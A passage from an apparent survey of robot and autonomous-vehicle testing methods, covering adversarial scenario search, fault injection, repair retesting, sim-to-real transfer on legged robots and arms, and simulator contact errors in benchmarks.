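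The tree supports this explanation but can't confirm it, because it shows only which conditions go together with failures. The engineers would next widen the camera's view in the simulator and rerun scenarios from the region. If the car still hit the pedestrians, they would have to look for another cause, such as the software that tracks pedestrians.

A missing region can also be informative. The researchers were surprised that curved roads did not appear among the dangerous conditions in early results. They traced this to an error in the sensor's estimate of the time to collision, which had caused some actual collisions to count as harmless.

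Decision trees describe slanted failure regions poorly, because each question concerns a single parameter and so each of the tree's regions is a box. The corridor's failure region slants because faster pedestrians have to step out later to get hit, so a tree can only approximate it with several boxes. An engineer may then mistake one problem for several.

### Comparing two nearly identical scenarios

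Mullins's search for performance boundaries gives the engineer a pair of similar scenarios that end differently. The different outcomes must come from the differences between the scenarios or from chance variation between runs.

In the largest study in the dissertation, Mullins varied 18 parameters of a simulated underwater vehicle's mission. The vehicle had to survey several areas, surface to transmit data during a set time window, and return home without hitting obstacles or entering a forbidden zone. The search favoured regions of the parameter space where neighbouring results differed a lot and where it had run few tests. After about 880,000 valid runs, another algorithm grouped the results by type of outcome and paired scenarios with their nearest neighbours from other groups.

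In one pair of scenarios, the vehicle returned safely in the first but didn't complete its mission. In the second, it completed the mission but crossed the forbidden zone on the way back. The start time and the order of the survey areas were the same in both. The small obstacles were in different places, but the vehicle never came near them. The remaining difference was the transmission window, which was shorter in the second scenario.

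According to Mullins, the shorter window made the vehicle give up earlier on finding a way past a barrier, so it had enough fuel left to finish the mission. Later it got stuck between the barriers and the forbidden zone. When its fuel ran low, its safety rules sent it home through the zone. This explanation is a good hypothesis, and an engineer could test it by changing only the length of the window.

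Two scenarios can seem close together and still have other outcomes between them. After choosing five pairs for trials in water, Mullins sampled more densely around them. The scenarios in one pair, which was meant to show when the vehicle abandons a waypoint, were 0.34 apart on a scale where each parameter runs from 0 to 1. The new samples included scenarios only 0.04 to 0.05 away that differed in whether the vehicle continued its mission after transmitting, which is a separate decision. An engineer who had compared only the original pair might have confused the two decisions.

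Chance can also produce a misleading pair. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added currents and navigation errors to the simulation and ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in the first run, missed part of its mission in the second and entered a forbidden zone in the third. The vehicle's estimate of its position had drifted, and its planner didn't allow for that.

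If a scenario fails half the time, two runs of it have a 50% chance of ending differently. A tester who ran two neighbouring scenarios once each could easily mistake such a chance difference for an effect of an obstacle's position. Running both scenarios repeatedly and comparing their failure rates avoids this mistake. Noise also affects the search. In tests on artificial functions, Mullins and colleagues found that the search located boundaries better than evenly spread samples did, until the boundary became so blurred that outcomes were uncertain almost everywhere.

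### Failures that no single component causes

Some failures occur only when several features run together. A few months after the decision-tree study, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues presented FITEST, a search for such cases, in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*. They tested two versions of a self-driving system from IEE, both with four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles.

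Each feature sends its own commands to the brakes and accelerator, and an integration component selects which commands the car follows. If a pedestrian steps onto the road while the car ahead is speeding up, cruise control sends a command to accelerate while pedestrian protection sends one to brake. The engineers had written priority rules for the conflicts they knew about, and the two versions used different rules.

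For every branch in the integration component's code and every safety requirement, FITEST looks for a run that meets three conditions. The run reaches the branch, the component overrides the feature responsible for the requirement in an unsafe way, and the car violates the requirement. An override is unsafe if, for example, the car brakes less than the feature ordered. The score guides the search through these conditions in order. For a branch that gives cruise control priority and the requirement not to hit pedestrians, it works like this:

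| What happens in the run | Score |
|---|---|
| The software never reaches the branch | above 2 |
| It reaches the branch but doesn't unsafely override pedestrian protection | above 1, up to 2 |
| It unsafely overrides pedestrian protection, but the car misses the pedestrian | above 0, up to 1 |
| It unsafely overrides pedestrian protection, and the car hits the pedestrian | 0 |

Within each row, a run scores lower the closer it comes to the next condition. In the third row, for example, a distance *d* to the pedestrian gives a score of *d*/(*d* + 1), so a distance of 3 metres gives 0.75 and a distance of 0.5 metres gives 0.33. The search keeps the lowest-scoring run for each combination of branch and requirement, and stops working on a combination once a run scores 0.

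A violation might still come from a fault in the responsible feature, so the researchers reran each failing scenario with only that feature active. They counted an interaction failure only if the full system violated the requirement and the feature by itself did not. Such a result shows that the failure depends on the other features or on how the system combines them, but it doesn't identify the faulty rule. The car may also drive differently with only one feature active, and so never get into the dangerous situation.

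The comparison used the same search algorithm with three different goals. Each ran 20 times on each version, for 12 hours per run, and found this many interaction failures on average:

| Goal of the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe overrides and violations | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All the searches reached every branch of the integration component, so testing every branch was not enough to find these failures. The comparison somewhat favours FITEST, because it counts only the type of failure that FITEST looks for. A search for any violation may also have found faults in single features, which a developer would want to know about. FITEST also needs access to the integration component's code, although it treats the features as black boxes.

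Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random, with videos of the full system and of the single feature. The engineers had not known about any of the four failures. They agreed that interactions had caused all of them and could suggest changes to the priority rules.

### Injecting faults into the scenario

Robots also fail because a sensor gives wrong readings or a command arrives late. Testers can include such faults in the scenario. This helps with diagnosis because they know exactly what went wrong and can rerun the scenario without the fault.

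*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robot arms on six manipulation tasks, using two kinds of control network. It covers eight types of fault, including hiding an object from the camera, swapping roles in the instruction, changing an object's friction, delaying one arm's commands and releasing an object too early during a handover.

To check the method, the researchers ran 1,600 tests with a fault and repeated each twice, once as an exact replay and once as a control in which the intervention had no effect. All 1,600 replays matched the original behaviour, and EAST never attributed a safety violation in a control to a fault that hadn't occurred. Without the replays and controls, an engineer couldn't rule out that the robot had failed by chance or would have failed without the fault.

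Of the 1,600 runs with a fault, 699 violated a safety requirement and another 370 failed the task without violating one. All 200 early releases counted as violations, but this may be weak evidence about the control networks, because letting go of an object before the other hand is ready is itself unsafe. In a later comparison, 82 of EAST's runs completed the task despite a violation, so a tester who looked only at task success would have missed those violations.

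Unlike an adaptive search, EAST fixes its list of tests in advance, so earlier results don't affect later tests. Each test contains only one fault, so EAST can't find failures that require two. With equal budgets, it exposed the robots to the intended dangers about as often as random valid tests did, and a simple rule-based method triggered safety violations 6.7 percentage points more often than EAST. EAST's advantages are its systematic coverage of fault types and its records of what happened in each run.

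In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos use a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of scenarios and faults that cause severe and varied failures. They tested a simulated military convoy in which an autonomous vehicle follows a leader. The algorithm could block the GPS signal, shift the reported position by a constant amount, or make it drift, and it chose when each fault began and how long it lasted. The score compares each run with a fault-free run, so it can distinguish a vehicle that barely completes its route from one that completes it easily.

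The search found many more failures than random fault injection did. The vehicle failed by falling too far behind, running out of time or leaving the path. In the last generation, an offset of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause a failure.

An engineer can find out which of these two faults matters by running the scenario four times: with neither fault, with the offset, with the drift and with both. If only the run with both faults fails, the vehicle can cope with either fault but not the combination. If the drift alone is enough, the offset is irrelevant in this scenario. That is quite possible, since the drift adds more than 1.1 metres after 11 seconds. (If the outcome varies between runs, the engineer needs several runs of each kind.)

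### Scoring each part of a requirement

A cause is easier to find if the test result shows what the robot did wrong. Benchmarks often hide this by combining several conditions into a single score. The robustness described earlier has a similar drawback, because it gives only the smallest margin among requirements joined by "and".

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that calculates the robustness of each part separately while the robot runs in a simulator. In one example, from the RoboDojo benchmark, a two-armed robot has to stack three bowls and then return its arms to their starting positions. The model π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 attempts. The benchmark gave all six failures the same score, 15 out of 100.

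The separate scores show three kinds of failure. In one attempt, the robot stacked the bowls correctly but didn't return its arms. In another, it returned its arms, but the bowls had tipped over. In the other four, it failed at both. An engineer might investigate the first failure by checking how the model detects that it has finished, and the second by checking how it places and releases the bowls. With only the six identical scores, the engineer would have had no reason to treat the failures differently.

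Splitting up a safety requirement can help in the same way. In another task, robots had to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit checked whether the contact force on the robot stayed below 140 newtons. The force exceeded this limit in 42 of 49 successful runs by OpenVLA-OFT and 47 of 50 by π0.5, each time while a finger was pressing the stove's button.

Most of these violations were brief, so the researchers changed the requirement. The force must now always stay below 280 newtons, and if it rises above 140, it must drop back below that within half a second. Only 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's runs and 12 of π0.5's violated the new requirement. The robot pressed for too long in 14 and 9 of these, respectively, and in the rest, the force spiked above 280 newtons for a single step. A robot that keeps pressing a button probably needs a different repair from one that hits it too hard.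 The scores can't show why either failure happened, so the engineer still has to form a hypothesis and test it.

### Checking whether a repair worked

A repair can make a known failure disappear without removing the weakness behind it. Suppose the developers of the corridor robot respond to the collision by lowering its speed from 1 to 0.8 m/s. They rerun the original case, then the whole failure region from the first table, and every case passes.

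The robot is hardly any safer. It now reaches the doorway later, so the same start times no longer bring the robot and pedestrian together. It used to hit walking pedestrians who stepped out between 8.4 and 9.7 seconds, and now it hits those who step out between 10.8 and 12.3 seconds. A new search limited to start times below 10 seconds would find no failures.

The problem is easier to see if the scenario specifies how far the robot is from the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian steps out. The robot collided with walking pedestrians when this distance was between 0.3 and 1.6 metres before the repair, and between 0.2 and 1.3 metres after it, so the failure region has shrunk slightly and barely moved. Testers should therefore describe a failure region in terms of the suspected cause where they can, and search beyond the old limits after a repair.

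If a new search finds failures, the developers can run those cases on the old software. The repaired robot hits a pedestrian who steps out at 11.5 seconds, but the old robot had already passed the doorway by then, so the repair created this failure. If the old robot had failed too, the weakness would have existed before the repair, and the first search might have missed it because other failures were easier to find.

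Different retests answer different questions:

| Retest | What a failure would show |
|---|---|
| The original case | the repair doesn't work even there |
| New cases from the old failure region | the repair fits only the saved case |
| A new search over a wider range | weaknesses remain or have moved |
| Ordinary tasks | the repair may have damaged normal performance |
| The updated software with the repair switched off, on the original case | the repair, not another change in the update, fixed the case |

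The ordinary tasks matter because retraining on hard scenes can make a robot worse at easy ones, as happened to π0.5 after training on Q-DEG's scenes. Mullins also recommends rerunning scenarios close to a performance boundary after a software update, because small changes in the software are most likely to alter the outcome there. The new outcome may be better or worse, so the tester has to check which.

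When outcomes vary by chance, one passing run is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the robot failed the case in 10% of runs before the repair, it has to pass 29 times in a row afterward before the chance of an unrepaired robot doing the same falls below 5%.

Priority rules like those in the self-driving system are especially likely to replace one failure with another. A rule that always lets the car brake for a changing traffic light may prevent it from running a red light but cause a crash with the car behind. IEE's engineers had already tried two sets of rules, and FITEST found several previously unknown interaction failures in both. The study did not report tests of the changes the engineers proposed afterwards. Only a new search on the changed system can show whether such changes help. The next section describes how researchers carried out this sequence of attack, repair and second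 attack on a four-legged robot.

The new search should have at least as many runs as the old one. If almost every search of the old software found a failure within the first 50 runs, and several searches of 5,000 runs over a wider range find none in the repaired software, the repair has probably made failures much harder to find. The developers still can't conclude that no failures are left.

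## Evidence from physical robots and industrial use

A failure found in simulation might never happen on the real robot, because simulated sensors, motors and contacts are approximations. The most direct check is to repeat the failing case on hardware. This is slow and can damage the robot, so researchers usually repeat only a few selected cases.

### Making a four-legged robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries to topple ANYmal, the four-legged inspection robot. They started in simulation with a simple controller that walks without seeing the ground. The robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s on a flat floor while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. For comparison, they ran four standard push tests with the same force limits:

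- one random push that stays constant
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength, in a new random direction every two seconds
- a random push that lasts 0.2 seconds

None of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary toppled the robot every time. A thousand random trials without a fall rule out a failure probability above about 0.3%, but only for pushes drawn in the same way. The adversary could read the robot's state and adjust its push at every control step, so it produced sequences that the random tests would almost never generate.

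Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot. Each had five minutes with a joystick, and could push the robot and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that was limited to five changes a second and had no access to the joint readings needed 1.4 seconds. The adversary had trained on many simulated falls and the volunteers had far less practice, so the results don't show what an expert could do in a week, but they suggest that a short manual test will usually miss this weakness.

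The second target was a much better controller. A team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's competition for robots in caves and tunnels, and it rarely failed in the real world. Shi and colleagues let the adversary interfere in three ways:

| What the adversary changes | Limit |
|---|---|
| Walking commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
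| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° of error in each direction |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

They chose these limits to match conditions the robot could meet in use. When they compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3°. They also limited how fast each value could change. The first version of the adversary jumped back and forth between the extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do, so they added a penalty that made its output smoother.

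The adversary's reward was designed to cause falls. The adversary lost a point for each time step without a failure and gained points for tilting the robot's body, shaking it or overloading its joints. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded an adversary for lowering the controller's training score, the robot walked badly but stayed up. Most of that score measures things like how closely the robot follows its speed command, so an adversary can lower it without causing a fall.

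In simulation, no single kind of disturbance toppled the robot, but any two together did. Real falls seem to be similar. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to protect themselves as they fall, lists six causes of falls seen in hardware experiments and notes that real falls usually combine several, such as sensor drift and a push. A tester who varies one kind of disturbance at a time could miss many of these falls.

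Shi and colleagues left the forces on the feet out of the real-robot test because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. Adverse commands with orientation errors of up to 3° made ANYmal fall both in simulation and on a real floor. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed upright in both. The agreement between simulation and reality at both error levels is good evidence that the weakness is in the controller rather than the simulator.

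The physical test didn't show a complete fall, because an early stop cut in to protect the hardware before the robot reached the ground. The paper doesn't give the number of physical trials, so the result doesn't show how reliably the attack works. A different sequence of errors within 2° might still topple the robot, since the 2° version was a scaled-down copy of the 3° attack.

### Repairing the controller and attacking it again

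Shi and colleagues then retrained the Subterranean Challenge controller in simulation. Each training run had a 5% chance of including the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because a robot that falls too often during training can become overcautious.

None of the new adversaries trained against the repaired controller succeeded, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator gave it extra pushes. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the repaired one. The repair had little effect on ordinary walking. On four kinds of simulated terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s.

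The new adversaries may still have missed a weakness, and experiments with the simple controller show how this can happen. In the first attack, Shi and colleagues allowed sideways pushes in only one direction, then retrained the controller against them. When they allowed pushes in both directions, a new adversary toppled the robot by pushing the other way. If they had kept the original limit for the second attack, they might have concluded that retraining had fully fixed the controller.

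In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues let the adversary use both directions from the start, but trained the initial controller without strong sideways pushes. The first adversary still found failures on only one side. After they repaired the controller, a second adversary found failures on the other side, and a second repair made the robot sturdier on both. Testers therefore need several rounds, or several adversaries with different rewards. By changing the weights in the reward, they also found cases in which the robot's body hit its own front leg or a knee motor exceeded its torque limit.

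The attacks on the physical robot took place on flat ground for safety. In simulation, an adversary that could sense the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase and then made it fall there. Nobody has shown how the repaired robot would handle such an attack on real stairs.

### Later tests on legged robots

Later work has made such adversaries more selective. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an adversary for humanoids that also learns when to interfere, because a disturbance usually has little effect when the robot is stable. It uses this adversary to train more robust movement. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks ANYmal again, but evaluates the attacks in a physics simulator.

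*Not an Accident* (October 2026) reported attacks on a real humanoid's safety filters, which came from SPARK, the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues had used for stress tests in simulation. The researchers searched for arrangements of goals and obstacles in which a filter fails to prevent a collision, then set up selected arrangements around the real robot. For every filter they evaluated, the real humanoid failed in the same way as the simulated one.

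This confirmation is useful because a filter is meant to prevent these collisions. But the trials covered only the upper body, since nobody had properly tested whether SPARK could transfer whole-body behaviour from simulation to hardware. The researchers also had to choose obstacle settings they could reproduce faithfully, and the scenarios this excluded may be the ones in which simulation and reality differ most.

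### Printing objects that a robot arm can't handle

With a robot arm, a tester can also change the shape of the object. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for slightly deformed versions of ordinary objects that make a trained robot fail. Each object is a surface made of small triangles, and the search works like this:

1. A vision-language model looks at the object from several sides and proposes points to move. It ranks them by how plausible the deformed object would be and how likely the robot is to fail. A person can choose the points instead.
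2. The search moves these points. A solver deforms the surrounding surface smoothly while holding other points fixed.
3. The simulator runs the robot with the new shape in many starting positions and measures the success rate.
4. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, changes some of their points again and repeats the process.

Goel and colleagues tested a grasping system on 22 household objects in simulation. The deformations found by their search lowered its success rate by an average of 76.3% relative to the original shapes. Random deformations of the same points lowered it by 65.1%, so the search made some difference, but much of the drop came from deforming the objects at all. When they limited how far the points could move on average, the search still found deformations that lowered the success rate by 58.3%.

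They then printed some of the shapes in plastic. Two were versions of a plug that an arm had to insert into a socket, with 40 attempts for each shape. The control network got only numerical state information, with no camera images. Goel and colleagues also retrained one copy of the network on each shape, entirely in simulation, and tested both copies on the real arm:

| Plug | Network | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
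|---|---|---|---|
| Original | before retraining | 96% | 90% |
| Shape 1 | before retraining | 25% | 22.5% |
| Shape 2 | before retraining | 45% | 55% |
| Shape 1 | retrained on shape 1 | 87.8% | 90% |
| Shape 2 | retrained on shape 2 | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Original | retrained on shape 1 | 87.5% | 85% |
| Original | retrained on shape 2 | 96% | 95% |

The simulation predicted the real results well. The drop on shape 1 is far too large to be chance. Nine successes in 40 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 38%, while 36 in 40 give 76% to 97%. Goel and colleagues say that retraining didn't harm performance on the original plug. But after retraining on shape 1, the network's success rate on that plug fell by 8.5 percentage points in simulation and 5 on the real arm. The real difference would be only two attempts in 40, but it is in the same direction as the simulated one.

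A different arm tried to grasp two printed household objects, with 20 attempts each. Success fell from 80% for the original mustard bottle to 30% for the deformed one, and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. As in Q-DEG's trials on a real arm, 20 attempts give only a rough figure, and the true success rate for the deformed bottle could be from about 12% to 54%.

Every deformed plug printed for the trials had failed in simulation, so the trials can't show whether the simulator separates harmful deformations from harmless ones. Goel and colleagues tested each retrained network only on the original plug and the shape used in its retraining. A new search might quickly find another shape that makes the network fail.

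These are failures to complete a task, such as a plug twisting in the gripper, and they don't necessarily hurt anyone. Goel and colleagues add that good transfer for a plug doesn't guarantee good transfer for other objects or tasks. Their method also doesn't identify why a shape causes failure, so an engineer has to work that out by hand.

### Testing dangerous scenes in generated video

Some scenes are too dangerous to set up with a real robot, such as a person's hand next to an object the robot is about to grab. They are also hard to build in an ordinary simulator, which needs a physical model of every object. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead used Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given the current camera images and a series of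 planned robot positions, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next.

The robot's control network receives these generated images as if they came from real cameras and plans the next second of movement. The video model then generates images of the result, and the two repeat this for eight seconds. An image editor creates a new scene by adding an object to a real overhead photograph, and another version of Veo generates the other three camera views.

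For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes paired with requests and used a language model to filter the pairs. Each pair had to include a hazard, and it had to be impossible to judge whether an action was safe from the image or the request alone. The situation also had to be ambiguous. For example, "pick up the bottle" could refer to two bottles, one of them dangerous. The researchers left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without running the robot. They fixed the scenes in advance, so this wasn't an adaptive search.

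In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand beside it. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it, which could break the screen. Choromanski and colleagues repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

So the video model can reveal real weaknesses, but the paper doesn't report how many generated scenes the team repeated with props or how often the real outcome matched the generated one. The two examples therefore don't show how often the model raises false alarms. They also can't show how many hazards it misses.

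The paper reports more than 1,600 real trials, which measured how well the robot completed tasks, not how safe it was. The video model accurately ranked eight versions of the control network by their performance in these trials, but it consistently predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. It also correctly predicted that giving the robot unfamiliar objects to handle would reduce success more than changing the background or adding extra objects to the table.

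This makes the video model more credible in general, but a safety test can depend on details that matter less for a ranking. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate, and they show a video in which an object appears out of nowhere. In a hazard scene, such an error could create a danger or hide one. People also had to score the videos, which last eight seconds, too short to show a hazard that develops slowly.

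### How many real failures does the simulator miss?

A study that runs only the cases that failed in simulation on hardware can find false alarms, but not failures that did not appear in simulation. To find those, the tester must also run cases that looked harmless in simulation, as Sohail and colleagues did in October 2026 with the track-following Leo Rover and their patches of camera noise.

The search had produced 600 sets of patches. Sohail and colleagues picked 30 that had made the simulated rover leave the track, spread evenly over early, middling and late failures. They picked another 30 that had not, spread over small, medium and large disturbances. Each set ran twice in simulation, because the simulator varies from run to run, and once on the real rover. The researchers compared each simulated run with the real one, which makes 120 comparisons:

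| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The simulator predicted a failure in 61 comparisons, and the real rover failed in 58 of them. The simulator's precision, the share of predicted failures that were real, is therefore 58/61, or 0.95. The rover also failed in 28 comparisons where the simulator predicted no failure, for a total of 86 real failures. The simulator's recall, the share of real failures that it predicted, is therefore 58/86, or 0.67.

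The 28 missed failures are comparisons, although the paper describes them as disturbances. A disturbance counts twice if both of its simulated runs missed the failure and once if only one did, so the 28 comparisons come from between 14 and 28 disturbances. The 86 comparisons with a real failure come from 43 of the 60 disturbances, because each disturbance has two simulated runs.

Since 43 of the 60 disturbances made the real rover fail, predicting failure every time would have been right in 72% of cases. The simulator's 95% precision is clearly better, but the gap is smaller than that figure alone suggests.

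The recall depends on how the researchers chose their sample. In the simulator, a typical search produced disturbances of which 70% made the rover fail, whereas the hardware sample was half and half. Suppose that, as in the sample, 95% of predicted failures are real and 47% of the disturbances that look harmless (28 of 59) also cause a real failure. The recall would then change with the share of disturbances that fail in simulation:

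| Share that fails in simulation | Recall |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.18 |

Recall could therefore be much higher or lower in another set of tests with the same simulator. The 47% is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how far to trust a simulation that shows no failure. For these disturbances, such a simulation deserved little trust, since the real rover left the track almost half the time.

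Part of the disagreement may come from the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends. The researchers chose different shapes to see whether their results would carry over to another track. But a disturbance that is harmless on a long straight may push the rover off in a tight bend, even if the simulator reproduces the rover perfectly. The oracles also differed. In simulation, the rover failed when it got too far from the centre line. On the real track, it failed only when both front wheels had crossed the tape and the camera had lost sight of the line. The study can't separate these effects from errors in the simulator.

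Sohail and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including sensor noise, friction and lighting. *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026) gives an example of a failure that a simulator missed. On hardware, a humanoid stacking boxes sometimes misjudged the direction it was facing. This never happened in simulation because the simulator gave the robot its exact position and direction, which the real robot had to work out from printed markers and its own motion sensors. Even a long search in that simulator could therefore have missed the error.

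The researchers ran each disturbance only once on the real rover, so some of the disturbances in the 34 comparisons where it stayed on the track may still be dangerous. To guard against failures with other causes, they monitored the battery and required the rover to complete two laps without a disturbance after each recharge or reconnection.

When the rover failed in both settings, disturbances that caused early failures in simulation also tended to cause early failures on the real track, with a correlation of 0.62. A tester with time for only a few physical runs could use the simulator to pick the most severe cases. The tester would still have to run a disturbance on the rover to check that it is harmless.

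### Surrealist at ANYbotics

Companies care more about whether a search helps them build a better robot than about whether a single failure transfers. The most detailed public account comes from ANYbotics, the Swiss company that makes ANYmal. Khatiri and colleagues, two of whom work there, adapted Surrealist, a search tool for drones, to the company's robot. Surrealist moves and resizes obstacles to bring the robot closer to them. The integration took three months.

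In the pilot, which ran in simulation, the robot had to walk ten metres past obstacles. The team started from five hand-made layouts, including two boxes, a narrow corridor and an L-shaped corridor. They used the search to generate 429 obstacle courses against an experimental navigation algorithm, A, then ran a newer algorithm, B, on the same courses. Finally, they generated 422 new courses against B:

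| Algorithm | Courses generated against | Reached the goal | Safety stop | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

The robot succeeded in 40.3% of runs, and most of the others presumably timed out. A safety stop halts the robot before it hits anything, so a failed run doesn't imply a crash.

The courses showed the engineers that A struggled with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes it went in too close to the obstacles and triggered a safety stop, and sometimes it failed to enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another way. It did worst in the L-shaped corridor, where it reached the goal in only 23.1% of runs.

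B's advantage came entirely from fewer safety stops, since its share of other outcomes was slightly higher than A's. Like any comparison on saved cases, the one on A's courses is biased against A. But B's success rate was only about three points lower on the courses generated against B than on A's, so most of its lead probably reflects a real improvement on these layouts.

In one layout, with two boxes at different distances, B had a higher success rate on its own courses (89.8%) than on A's (69.2%). Safety stops were also more common on B's courses, at 8.3% compared with 0%, but other outcomes were less common, at 1.9% compared with 30.8%. The fitness function probably explains this. It gives better scores to courses that bring the robot close to obstacles, which leads to safety stops. A course on which the robot hesitates at a distance and runs out of time scores poorly, so the search is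 unlikely to keep it.

After the pilot, the company used the tool for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next release. The results are confidential, so the evidence for this period comes mainly from a survey of eight engineers. All of them rated the tool as effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and one said they would not release a navigation algorithm without testing it this way. Only three of the eight had used the tool, while the others knew it from presentations and discussions. All eight watched a 14-minute video about it before answering. The survey is good evidence that engineers found the tool useful, but it can't show how many accidents the tool prevented.

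In field tests of the current release, engineers found two new types of failure, and the team then generated simulated courses to reproduce and study them. One engineer said they had never seen a failure that Surrealist hadn't already shown. The field failures make that doubtful as a general rule, although earlier courses may have contained similar cases that nobody had noticed.

The company has since moved part of the testing to an earlier stage. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) reports that a suite of 400 courses used to take more than four hours to run. It now takes less than ten minutes on a laptop, using a simulator that runs many robots at once on a graphics processor. Developers can therefore check a newly trained navigation network before they build it into the full software.

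Several simulated robots attempt each course, and the software reports the average share of robots that collide and the share of courses in which at least one robot collides. Suppose ten robots attempt each of 400 courses, and in 40 courses exactly one of them collides. The average collision rate is 1%, but the second figure is 10%, which makes a rare failure harder to overlook. Developers have to keep the number of robots the same when they compare versions, because the second figure rises with more attempts. If 5% of attempts at a course end in a collision, ten robots have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 40 robots have an 87% chance.

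The obstacles in the pilot were simple shapes that stood still, and faster simulation doesn't make the courses more realistic. Engineers in the survey pointed to gaps such as sensor noise, moving objects and the irregular shapes of real industrial equipment. ANYbotics still tests new navigation software on real robots at its own sites and at pilot customers' sites. Finding out whether the search has made ANYmal safer would require comparing collisions and safety stops at customers' sites before and after the company adopted it, and no such figures are public.

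## Audits of simulators and scoring rules that produce false failures

A search that is rewarded for failures keeps any scenario with a good score, whatever produced the score. In the Dawn tests, two of the three apparent flaws were in the testers' own scripts. On the Leo Rover, nearly all the failures that the simulator predicted were real, but other simulators may do worse. Engineers can catch many false failures without hardware, using a different check for each possible source:

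| Possible source of the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Physics engine | replay the run exactly, change one engine setting and see whether the failure disappears |
| Chance variation between runs | run the scenario again several times |
| Scoring rule | apply it to a robot that does the task well |
| Connection between robot and simulator | use the same connection for a task the robot can already do |
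| Scenario | look for any behaviour that would have avoided the failure |

### Correctly placed objects that fly away

A simulated robot can do its task correctly and still fail because of the physics engine, the part of the simulator that calculates motion and contact. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their tool SimuGuard, presented in October 2026, attaches to an existing benchmark and records every step of the physics calculation.

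The main test used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with the robot's movements. In five of the tasks, the robot puts an object into a basket or stacks bowls, so the object ends up against a thin wall. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained a contact error, in which an object suddenly moved faster than the robot or gravity could have moved it. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained a contact error.

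In one episode, the robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond physics step, while the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happened between two frames.

SimuGuard looks for objects that change speed abruptly just after a contact, then discards cases with an ordinary explanation. For example, an object that falls 10 centimetres reaches about 1.4 metres per second, so SimuGuard flags it only if it moves faster than about 2.1 metres per second, which is 1.5 times that speed. It also discards cases where the robot was pushing a container with the object inside.

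RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. In the can task, 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations contained a contact error. This is good evidence that the errors aren't specific to LingBot-VA. The errors also affected which scenes were in the test, because RoboTwin skips any scene where its demonstration fails.

### Replaying a run with one setting changed

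An episode can contain a contact error and fail for another reason. It can even succeed, as 19 of LingBot-VA's episodes on the five tasks did, since a can sometimes lands back in the basket. To find out whether the error decided the outcome, Zhou and colleagues replayed each episode:

1. They rebuilt the starting scene and applied the recorded motor commands from the first physics step. The replay matched the original exactly, down to the last digit.
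2. A tenth of a second before the error, they changed one setting, so that the engine could push the affected object out of an overlap at no more than 1 metre per second. They restored the setting 0.2 seconds after the error.
3. They scored the replay with the benchmark's own rule.

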